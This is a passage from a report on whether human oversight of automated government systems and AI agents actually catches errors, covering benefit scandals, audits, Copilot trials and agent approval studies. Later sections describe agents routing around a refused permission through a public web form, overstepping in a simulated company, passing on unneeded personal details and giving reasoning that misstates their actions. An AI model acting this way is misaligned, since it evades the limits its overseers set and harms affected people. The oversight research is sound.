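Officials also had little room to be lenient. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, parents who could prove they had paid all but a small part of their childcare costs could still lose the whole year's allowance and owe tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

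Checking only the families a model has flagged can make a poor model look good. Suppose officials check 100 flagged families and find ten with a missing receipt. The model seems to have caught ten offenders. If officials had also checked 100 families chosen at random, they might have found ten missing receipts among them too, and realised that the model was no better than chance.

The model was only part of the affair. In separate investigations, officials suspected whole childminding agencies of fraud and stopped payments to the parents who used them. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised one such case, which involved 232 families. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") criticised the tax authority, ministers, lawmakers and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation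 of at least €30,000.

Many of the people who harmed these families were therefore exercising human judgement. Showing officials the reasons for a high score might have revealed that the system used nationality, but it wouldn't have let them ask for a small repayment instead of a ruinous one.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's MiDAS, which falsely accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, was closer to Robodebt. It began operating in October 2013 and mostly applied fixed rules. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly across a three-month period, so someone who had worked for only part of it could appear to have hidden income while on benefits.

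The only check before many of these accusations was a questionnaire that asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information. They had ten days to answer. If they didn't, or gave an answer the software treated as an admission, the agency could demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

MiDAS is unusual because the state later re-examined both the fraud accusations the software had made alone and those involving staff. The agency finished its review in 2017 and found that 85 per cent of about 40,000 fully automated accusations were wrong. So were 44 per cent of about 22,600 accusations involving staff, which means almost 10,000 people were wrongly accused despite an official's involvement. The often-quoted figure of 93 per cent wrong comes from an early batch of the fully automated accusations.

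The figures don't show why. The officials may have trusted the flag, lacked the time to investigate or applied the same faulty rules as the software. Each explanation would need a different remedy.

The courts instead considered whether people had a fair chance to respond. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants continue to sue agency officials for taking their money without proper notice or a hearing. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state itself, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The agency had stopped making fully automated fraud findings about seven years earlier.

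### Discretion that officials never used

In a more recent Australian case, officials had a legal duty to exercise judgement but never did. Jobseekers must complete activities such as job applications to keep their benefits. In 2022 the law changed so that an official had to decide whether cancelling a payment was appropriate, even when a jobseeker had no reasonable excuse for missing an activity. Nobody added this step to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically.

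In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that officials "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration", according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The problem went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers came across it while advising on something else. The employment department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the department's quality checks had missed the problem. A check that only compares each case with the software's own rules won't reveal that the rules are wrong.

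Home care assessors in Australia have the opposite problem: they want to use their judgement, but the law doesn't let them. They collect the information but can't change the funding level that the Integrated Assessment Tool calculates from it. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors were promised the power to override the tool in early guidance, and that people had made 989 requests for review by June 2026. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) quotes the minister, Sam Rae, as telling critics that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". Assessors do still provide the input, but their complaint is that they can't change the result.

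In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, called the department's handling of the tool unreasonable and said the law should let assessors override mistakes. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anderson concluded that the department hadn't understood key parts of the legal framework it had created. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* adds that the department hadn't checked whether all the assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Those qualifications would matter more if assessors could overrule the tool.

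SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* points out that Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right. Anderson recommended an independent evaluation. The report is strong evidence that assessors can't correct the tool, but it can't show how often they would be right to correct it. The government expects the results of a separate independent review in the first half of 2027.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

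Investigators have settled most of the facts in the cases above, but the facts about a tool used by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, are still disputed. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends what caseworkers should do next, including enforcement action against adults and children. It handles the cases of roughly 41,000 people who may face removal from the UK, according to the International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*.

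In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, about IPIC and a second tool, which is used in electronic monitoring. The group argues that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review, and can't challenge the tools because they don't know enough about them. According to Computer Weekly, it also claims that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. A design nudge might be a screen that asks for a written reason only when a caseworker disagrees with the recommendation, like the one Polish job centres used.

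According to Eastern Eye (2024), the government says that an official reviews every recommendation and that IPIC helps caseworkers decide which cases to deal with first. This doesn't really answer the critics' fear, because a caseworker could open every case and still accept nearly every recommendation without much thought.

The press often describes IPIC as AI, but a training guide listed in Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* refers to "Business Rules", which suggests that at least part of IPIC applies fixed rules. Either way, the guide and the department's manuals can show what caseworkers are supposed to do, but to find out what they actually do, the ICO would need to check records of their decisions and re-examine a sample of cases.

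### What audit offices found

Audit offices can investigate before a scandal occurs, and several have examined how governments manage AI. They have mostly found that agencies lack basic evidence about their own systems.

In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed how seven law enforcement agencies used commercial facial recognition services. Staff had run about 60,000 searches while their agencies required no training in facial recognition. These searches return possible matches that a person has to judge, so the safeguard depends heavily on that person's training.

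The UK's National Audit Office examined the Universal Credit advances model in the same year. It reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had only a limited ability to test for unfair effects on different groups. The department was already telling the public that a person made every decision.

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed to meet its basic requirements. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems across the Dutch central government and found that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office found that about three-quarters of the AI models in use at the tax office had no completed data ethics assessment.

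Auditors have also found agencies giving a misleading picture of their oversight. In October 2025 Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a regulator that said it didn't use AI without human oversight, but whose online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been literally true, because a fee calculator need not be AI, but the public would probably have taken it to mean that a person checked the fees.

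A missing assessment doesn't prove that reviewers perform badly. Auditors usually look for documents because they can check them against something, such as a policy that requires them, but there is rarely an equivalent standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, criticises both reliance on a "human in the loop" and the lack of clear performance standards. The two problems are connected because an auditor can't fail a reviewer without a standard to apply.

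### What an auditor asks to see

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published a toolkit for auditing AI. The ICO's *Human review* lists what the regulator expects from an organisation whose staff check AI decisions. The table lists some of these expectations and what checking them could reveal in the cases above.

| What the ICO expects | What an auditor could learn from it | Where it would have helped |
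|---|---|---|
| A log of overrides, with reasons | Whether reviewers ever depart from the system, and why | Australian jobseekers: no official would have recorded a decision to keep a payment going |
| A test plan with a sampling method, target accuracy and tolerance | Whether anyone checks the outputs independently | Robodebt: DHS expanded the scheme without properly evaluating its pilot |
| Suitable qualifications and training | Whether reviewers can judge the output | Home care: the department hadn't checked every assessor's qualifications |
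| A manageable caseload | Whether reviewers have time to look | The Home Office: the time spent on each recommendation would help to test the critics' claim |
| Independence, and influence over senior decisions | Whether a reviewer's objection can change the system | Robodebt: the Commission called for better ways for frontline staff to raise problems |

The ICO also asks for a way to recheck reviewers' decisions, in case one of the reviewers is making things worse. This is sensible, because reviewers can introduce errors and most other rules treat them only as a safeguard.

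Most of these items are indirect evidence. A department could have a full override log, well-trained staff and small caseloads without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss. The toolkit's closest item to a test of this is "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. But the toolkit lists this only as an option to consider, so an organisation can meet the ICO's main expectations without trying it.

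### Two checks that worked

Robodebt also produced some of the best-documented examples of successful review. In one, a woman whom Glenn calls Ms C had studied and worked for several casual employers in 2013. The online system calculated that she owed $4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment in early November 2016 and later sent in payslips. In January an official recalculated the debt by hand and reduced it to $507.55.

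The official had real fortnightly earnings to work with and could replace the system's figure. The review corrected most of the debt, but it took 11 weeks, during which a debt collector demanded the full amount. Ms C said that she had lost a job because of the stress and that she had had suicidal thoughts.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against government decisions, found the underlying fault in Robodebt, which was that an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Several members cancelled debts for this reason. They were independent of DHS and could set its decisions aside. They also asked a better question than the Ombudsman, who had checked whether the software calculated debts correctly from the information it had. The tribunal members asked whether that information proved there was a debt at all.

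DHS corrected the individual cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal against the rulings, though an appeal might have produced a decision with wider effect. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn that they had a good case. The Commission recommended publishing such decisions when they raise significant points of law or policy.

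### Failures, usually late

Governments don't set up royal commissions to study benefits offices where reviewers catch the errors, so a reader who knew only these cases would probably be too pessimistic about human review. But the worst failures may also be missing from these cases, because an investigation usually depends on somebody noticing the harm and being able to complain.

Hindsight is also a problem, because a worried official's email looks like an obvious warning once investigators know that the scheme was unlawful. Investigators seldom examine how many similar worries were unfounded, so it is hard to say which warnings managers should have recognised at the time.

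Most of these findings also came too late for the people affected. Australian newspapers were reporting many wrong Robodebt demands by January 2017, but the Commission didn't report until July 2023. The Ombudsman's report on home care came sooner, less than a year after the tool became mandatory.

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes periodic audits of systems in use and mandatory reporting of incidents. Incident reports would reveal some failures sooner, but officials can report only the problems they notice. Regular audits could do more, particularly if auditors chose some systems at random rather than always in response to complaints. Auditors would then see ordinary offices as well as disastrous ones, and could begin to estimate how common each is.

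## Evidence on assistants and agents

Robodebt produced debts, MiDAS produced accusations, and the Dutch risk model produced flags, each of which an official could accept or reject. Assistants and agents seldom produce anything so simple to judge, and some of an agent's actions may take effect before anyone reviews them.

### Overseeing your own assistant

An official who asks an assistant to summarise a file is its user and usually its only overseer, because nobody else compares the summary with the file. These roles conflict because the official wants the summary to avoid reading the file, but has to read the file to know whether the summary is right.

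A wrong score is easier to catch than a wrong summary or transcript. The official can still compare a score with the facts of the case, but a summary or transcript often replaces those facts. Suppose a social worker records a home visit in which a mother says, "He didn't touch her," and the software writes, "He did touch her." The sentence reads naturally, so the social worker will notice the mistake only by remembering the conversation or replaying the recording. A colleague who reads the notes six months later has no reason to doubt them.

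Software that analyses public consultations has a similar problem. If it sorts 5,000 responses into 12 themes, an official can see whether the themes sound sensible. But nothing marks a response that was put in the wrong theme, and an objection that fitted none of the themes may be left out.

Links to the source help with some of these errors. Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. A page number makes it easy to check a claim in a summary, but to find out what the summary left out, the official has to read the whole file, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary.

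A draft can also shape a decision that no register lists as automated. Microsoft reports that work coaches at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) use its Copilot assistant to personalise advice for jobseekers. If Copilot leaves a training course out of its draft, the jobseeker may never hear about that course. The work coach still gives the advice, so the department can accurately say that a person decided what to recommend. The UK register covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, but a drafting tool will be listed only if someone recognises that it has that much influence.

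### What the Copilot trials measured

The largest UK trial gave Copilot to 20,000 government employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Participants included staff from DWP, the tax authority, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, according to the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 80 per cent of them used the tool.

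The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also evaluated its own trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and involved 3,549 staff. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), combines interviews with surveys of Copilot users, 1,716 of whom replied, and of a comparison group. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day, 73 per cent said the quality of their work had improved, and 65 per cent felt more fulfilled. The trial concentrated on central office staff, so it provides little evidence about the people who handle claims.

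These results are also limited because DWP didn't allocate licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial and relied on staff self-reports, as Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (2026) points out.

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) was more sceptical. It gave 1,000 staff Copilot for three months and looked at use, time, satisfaction and accuracy (Woolgar, 2025). It asked everyone in the pilot to keep a diary, and 32 per cent did. Most users saved time, but DBT found no evidence that this made them more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that scheduling took about 35 minutes longer with Copilot, and that nearly a third of staff said presentations and code reviews needed more verification.

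The extra verification is the best sign in these trials that staff were checking what Copilot wrote, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they found. DBT asked users about accuracy, but a user who misses an error will report that the output was accurate. DWP set out to assess efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work, not how well staff catch Copilot's mistakes.

Time savings can make poor oversight look like success. Suppose a report takes an hour to read and its summary takes five minutes. An official saves 55 minutes by reading only the summary, but nothing if they also check it against the whole report. A department therefore can't tell from an average saving whether it has a good tool or careless users. These trials are reasonable evidence that many staff like Copilot and find it useful, but oversight of it remains nominal until somebody compares a sample of finished work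 with the sources.

### One change of address, three databases

Agents add a different problem, because an official has to oversee actions as well as text. If Anna Brown moves house and reports her new address once, an agent could update her local tax record, benefits record and driving licence. This is a modest task, but *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), gives updating a customer database as an example of how agents bring new risks.

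| What the agent does | Approve | Watch | Stop | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds her record in each database | An official confirms the three matches | The official sees which records it opens | Stopping costs nothing | Nothing has changed yet |
| Plans the updates | The official accepts or edits the plan | The official reads the plan | Stopping costs nothing | Nothing has changed yet |
| Changes the tax record | The official approves the edit | A log shows the old and new addresses | Stopping prevents the later edits | The official restores the old address |
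| Changes the benefits record, which recalculates her housing support | The official approves the edit and the new amount | The payment system shows the new amount | The official can hold the next payment | The address is easy to restore, but a wrong payment needs separate correction |
| Changes the licence record and orders a new card | The official approves the order | The log shows the order | Stopping works until the card is in the post | The official can restore the record but can't recall the card |
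| Sends a confirmation letter | The official approves the letter | The official sees the draft | Stopping works until the letter goes out | Only a second letter can correct it |

Suppose there are two Anna Browns and the agent picks the wrong one in the benefits database. The best time to catch this is at the first step, when a different date of birth is visible and nothing has been changed. By the fourth step, the official sees a request to change an address to 14 Mill Lane, which looks fine because that is the correct new address. If the official approves it, a woman who hasn't moved may lose some of her housing support.

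Real agent failures often follow this pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred about 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but in most of these runs no agent acted on it. The tasks were mostly research, and the sample contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. The results do suggest that an official watching closely would often have had a chance to notice the error before the task failed.

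Undoing the damage may be harder. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get information from a coworker in a simulated company. It renamed its own account after the coworker, sent its question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent wouldn't have changed the account name back. So a government needs a record of what the agent changed in each database, as well as a switch that stops it.

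### Approval fatigue

If the official approves all six steps for each change of address, 40 cases produce 240 requests, and nearly all of them will probably be fine. People then tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue".

Mitchell and colleagues think the design of agents makes this worse. The person using an agent is trying to get something done, but also has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. The evidence for that judgement is scattered across the agent's plans, its reasoning, the tools it chose and its exchanges with other software. The agent also produces all this faster than anyone can read it.

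Most measurements come from software companies and programmers, because agents are most common in software work. The largest figures are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's own coding agent. Users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take an action. An approval rate can't show whether users are careless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure a detection rate.

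A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5 per cent did when it came after 50 or more requests. An official who received six requests per change of address would reach the fiftieth request during the ninth case.

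The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer or an official would. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was replacing human approval with an automated check as the default. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but Anthropic gives no false override rate for it, so the comparison is incomplete. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is still hard to dismiss.

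Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. Telling officials about the risks may therefore not be enough to make them careful.

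Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents working with files, and links 105 of them to weak user review. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, it might name a program without showing what the program would do to the files. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so an agency shouldn't read them as growing trust.

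Fewer approvals don't always mean less oversight. New users of Anthropic's agent let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reports. Experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent more, according to usage records that Wu and colleagues cite. They seem to be moving from an approval gate to live monitoring. That is an improvement only if they interrupt at the right moments, and the records don't show whether they do.

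### Looking at the finished work

An official could ignore the steps and check the result, which in the address example is the updated record. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 36 people who knew the programming language Python. Each used an agent on six tasks. In two of these, the agent's code contained an error but passed the software's basic checks. The researchers had told participants that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

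Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 errors they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An agency therefore can't find bad oversight by asking its staff how sure they are. Time spent on the task was a better indicator, since participants spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 6 minutes on those where they missed it.

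A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught half the silent errors in tasks that came straight after one in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The sample is very small, but the result fits the common complaint that attention fades when an agent usually works.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some took the shortcut of treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Staff in a benefits office might similarly take a green tick as proof that an address is correct when it means only that the postcode is valid.

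### Loss of skill

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that when a machine takes over a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. The operator must still step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

For example, an official who has changed addresses by hand for ten years knows that it is easy to confuse people who have the same name. A new official who has only ever approved an agent's changes may not think to check the date of birth. The office could gradually lose this knowledge as experienced officials retire.

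Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and professional skills. Much of this evidence is recent, and some is self-reported. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues adds some indirect support. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. If knowing the underlying work helps people catch errors, a tool that erodes this knowledge will also weaken oversight. But the experiment can't show whether anyone lost skills, because it compared different people on one occasion. It also included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

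Sceptics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while the work is under way. The Python experiment offers some support for the sceptics. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice with feedback may have helped, but officials often don't find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

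### Better approvals or limits set in advance

Researchers disagree about where to focus efforts to improve oversight. Mitchell and colleagues want to make the overseer's job possible. Software could ask officials to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that officials can judge them together. Employers could rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and keep the power to approve away from anyone who benefits from approval.

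In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the human's work should happen before and after the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. If she approves every reply, there is little point in having the agent. If she reviews only general patterns, she may learn too late that it has told a journalist about unpublished work. Baum and Laux, who both worked on this paper, also wrote the one that distinguishes gates from switches.

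Baum and colleagues propose that the leader write a *normative agenda*, which sets out the rules and values the agent must follow and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. They call this *anticipatory oversight* and present it as an addition to live intervention, because the agenda sets when the agent must call for a person.

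This approach also makes the person who sets the agenda answerable for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. In the address example, responsibility would shift from the official who repeatedly clicked "approve" to the manager who decided what the agent could do.

Their strongest objection is that better approvals would leave two problems unsolved, even if the official never tired and checked every step perfectly. The agent could work only as fast as the official, and some harms build up over many actions that each look acceptable.

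Mitchell and colleagues raise an equally serious objection to relying on limits set in advance. People use agents because agents can work out for themselves how to do a task, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure beforehand. A manager might tell an agent to ask for help if two people have the same name, but not think of a woman whose benefits record is still in her former name. The agent would then follow every rule and still change the wrong record. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the worry that anticipatory oversight could create an illusion of control.

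Permissions may also not match what the manager intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task when a user refuses a request. An agent with no access to the licensing database might therefore fill in the public web form instead, which its permissions allow but the manager wanted to prevent.

Experiments on improving how people approve an agent's work have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display for a web-browsing agent that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people found errors faster with the display, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. The study was small, but it suggests that a clearer display won't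 necessarily make approvals more reliable.

Asking people to review fewer, larger things looks more promising. Anthropic's users reject 3 per cent of requests for single actions but 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so these figures don't measure how often they catch mistakes. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with each command in a long series. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the responses about greater autonomy called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or ways to reverse what they do.

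The two sides partly agree, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval. An office could use limits for routine steps and require approval for the few that are hard to undo, such as the change to Anna Brown's housing support. But Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument without testing it, so an office that moves its staff from approving steps to writing rules still has to show that errors fall. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) sensibly suggest that an organisation should let an agent do more only when there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them, which a takeover button alone doesn't provide.

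### Rules for agents in Australia and Singapore

On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published guidance specifically for AI agents in government, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The addendum describes itself as best practice that agencies are "expected to apply", but many of its criteria use the word "must".

Agencies must make a person accountable for what an agent does, even when it acts alone over several steps. They must also keep a human in or on the loop. The Digital Transformation Agency says they can do this through live monitoring, reviews at key stages and a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Agencies must restrict each agent's access and prepare ways to shut it down or reverse its changes. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends, but doesn't require, that agencies prevent agents from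 bypassing approvals.

This set of controls is fuller than those in most of the general AI laws, and it deals directly with stopping an agent and undoing its actions. But the Digital Transformation Agency defines human oversight as mechanisms that "ensure human involvement", and its oversight criterion, like most others, sets no standard for how many of an agent's errors a person should catch.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is guidance for any public or private organisation that uses agents. The government launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May. It advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also recommends that approval requests be short and explain the risk, and that the system refuse by default if no supervisor is available.

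IMDA's most useful advice is to audit the reviewers as well as the agent. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change actions, how quickly they respond, and whether any reviewer behaves very differently from the rest. IMDA warns that a low override rate or a fast response may signal rubber-stamping, so managers can at least use these figures to decide where to look. IMDA also suggests asking reviewers for a written reason before they either approve or reject a high-risk action. This avoids Poland's mistake of asking counsellors to justify only their disagreements.

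The two governments differ on how far to trust an agent's account of its own reasoning. Australia suggests recording this reasoning so that people can review it, for example by prompting the model to "think step-by-step". IMDA cautions that the written reasoning may not accurately explain what the agent did. An official who reads only the reasoning could approve a bad action because the explanation sounds good. Officials can still use the reasoning if they check it against a log of the agent's actions.

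IMDA also tells organisations to identify the core skills in each job and give staff enough practice to keep them. Otherwise, there may be nobody who can do the work when the agent breaks down. This responds to the problem Bainbridge described, though it leaves each organisation to decide how much practice is enough.

### Agents already at work in government

GovTech, the Singaporean agency that builds digital public services, has described its use of agents in unusual detail in a case study that IMDA published. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, and it added Claude Code in April 2026. At first the agents could work only on lower-risk systems and couldn't use MCP, a common protocol for connecting to outside tools. GovTech then prepared central logging and a list of approved connections before starting to extend the agents to other agencies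 and, later, to contractors.

The first phase also led GovTech to replace some approvals of agents' actions with limits set in advance. To reduce the mental load on developers approving actions, it let them run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can carry out some commands without approval each time.

The case study covers which staff had the agents, what the agents could access and how the limits changed, which is more than most register entries offer. It leaves out how many actions developers approved or refused and how many errors they missed, although IMDA recommends tracking some of this in the same document. The agents write software rather than decide claims, so GovTech's experience may not carry over to a benefits office.

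Singapore has come closer to casework in a trial with Google of agents that operate a computer much as a person would. One agent helped people apply for social assistance. The testers checked whether it could leave out personal details that the application didn't need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on all the information it had. An applicant who glanced over the finished form might well have approved it, because the extra details could all have been true.

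## How to measure whether oversight works

An inspector can check whether an office oversees its AI properly by working through a checklist or running a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer and colleagues, describes what each would involve under the EU AI Act. With a checklist, the inspector might confirm that overseers have been adequately trained and warned about trusting AI too much, and that the system has a stop button. In a test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and made the right corrections.

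Checklists are cheap, and an inspector can use the same one in hundreds of offices. But an office can have every item on the list and still miss most errors. Tests measure which errors people catch, but they take time and need staff who know how to design a study. Results from one office also may not apply to another with different cases.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by ordering a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is misleading. Poland's job centres could truthfully have ticked a box saying that counsellors had the power to change a profile, although counsellors hardly ever did so. It makes more sense to use documents to establish facts such as who has the power to refuse, and tests to measure how well people do the job.

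### Six questions

The following six questions divide the work this way. They combine ideas from the laws, experiments, records and audits described so far, and no regulator has adopted them as a standard.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agency state its oversight? | A register entry or policy that says who acts, and when | A reader can't tell which type of oversight the agency uses |
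| Does it specify the person, their power and their time? | Job descriptions, written authority, caseloads | Nobody in particular is responsible, the reviewer can't refuse the output, or the caseload leaves too little time |
| Does the software enforce it? | Attempts to get round the check in a copy of the system | A decision takes effect without the promised review |
| Do people use it? | Logs of files opened, overrides, referrals and stops | Reviewers approve cases without opening the evidence |
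| Does it catch errors? | Seeded cases and blind review | Reviewers miss more errors than the agency's published limit, or spoil more outputs than they fix |
| Does it reduce harm? | Comparison with similar cases handled differently, and follow-up of the people affected | People suffer as much wrongful loss or delay as they would without the review |

If an agency has only stated that it has oversight and specified how it should work, that oversight is nominal. To call it functional, the agency needs evidence that reviewers catch errors. The purpose of oversight is to reduce harm, but that is the hardest result to prove.

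The agency should publish its limit for missed errors before it tests anyone, so that it can't choose a limit to suit the results.

### What documents and logs can settle

Checking whether an agency has stated its oversight takes a few minutes. A colleague from another department reads the register entry, then says who reviews the output and whether the review happens before or after the decision takes effect. If the colleague can't say, the entry needs rewriting.

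The time available for each review is almost as easy to check. An official who handles 240 cases in an eight-hour day without a break has two minutes for each. To find out whether that is enough, the agency can ask an experienced official to decide 20 typical cases without hurrying. If that takes 12 minutes a case, officials don't have time to carry out the review the agency has promised, and it can put off the more expensive tests until it changes the caseload. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement.

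To check enforcement, a tester tries to break the rules on a copy of the system. The tester might try to send a refusal without approval, approve 50 cases with one click, or approve a case without opening the file. The tester should also try to disagree with the AI and count how many more steps that takes than agreeing. This kind of test could have exposed the missing step in Australia's jobseeker software.

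Logs from the live system show whether people use their powers, but people can be active without checking the right things. In the experiment on coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants ran tests and inspected the results but often didn't make the one check that would have exposed the error. An official might similarly open a claimant's file and scroll through it without reaching the letter that matters.

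### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an AI recommends either paying or refusing each claim, and an official who overrides it always chooses the opposite. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate (the H and F of signal detection). Then:

- override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*
- remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

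Officials override a share *d* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones. The override rate counts both kinds of override. The remaining errors are the wrong outputs officials accepted and the correct outputs they overrode.

For example, two teams each review 10,000 cases in which 5 per cent of the AI's outputs are wrong. The morning team has a detection rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 1 per cent. The afternoon team has a detection rate of 10 per cent and a false override rate of about 2.6 per cent.

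| | Morning team | Afternoon team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected, of 500 | 200 | 50 |
| Correct outputs spoiled, of 9,500 | 95 | 245 |
| Total overrides | 295 | 295 |
| Errors before review | 500 | 500 |
| Errors after review | 395 | 695 |

Each team overrides the AI 295 times, but the morning team removes about a fifth of the errors, while the afternoon team adds 195 errors. If accuracy were all that mattered, the office would do better to let the AI decide the afternoon cases on its own.

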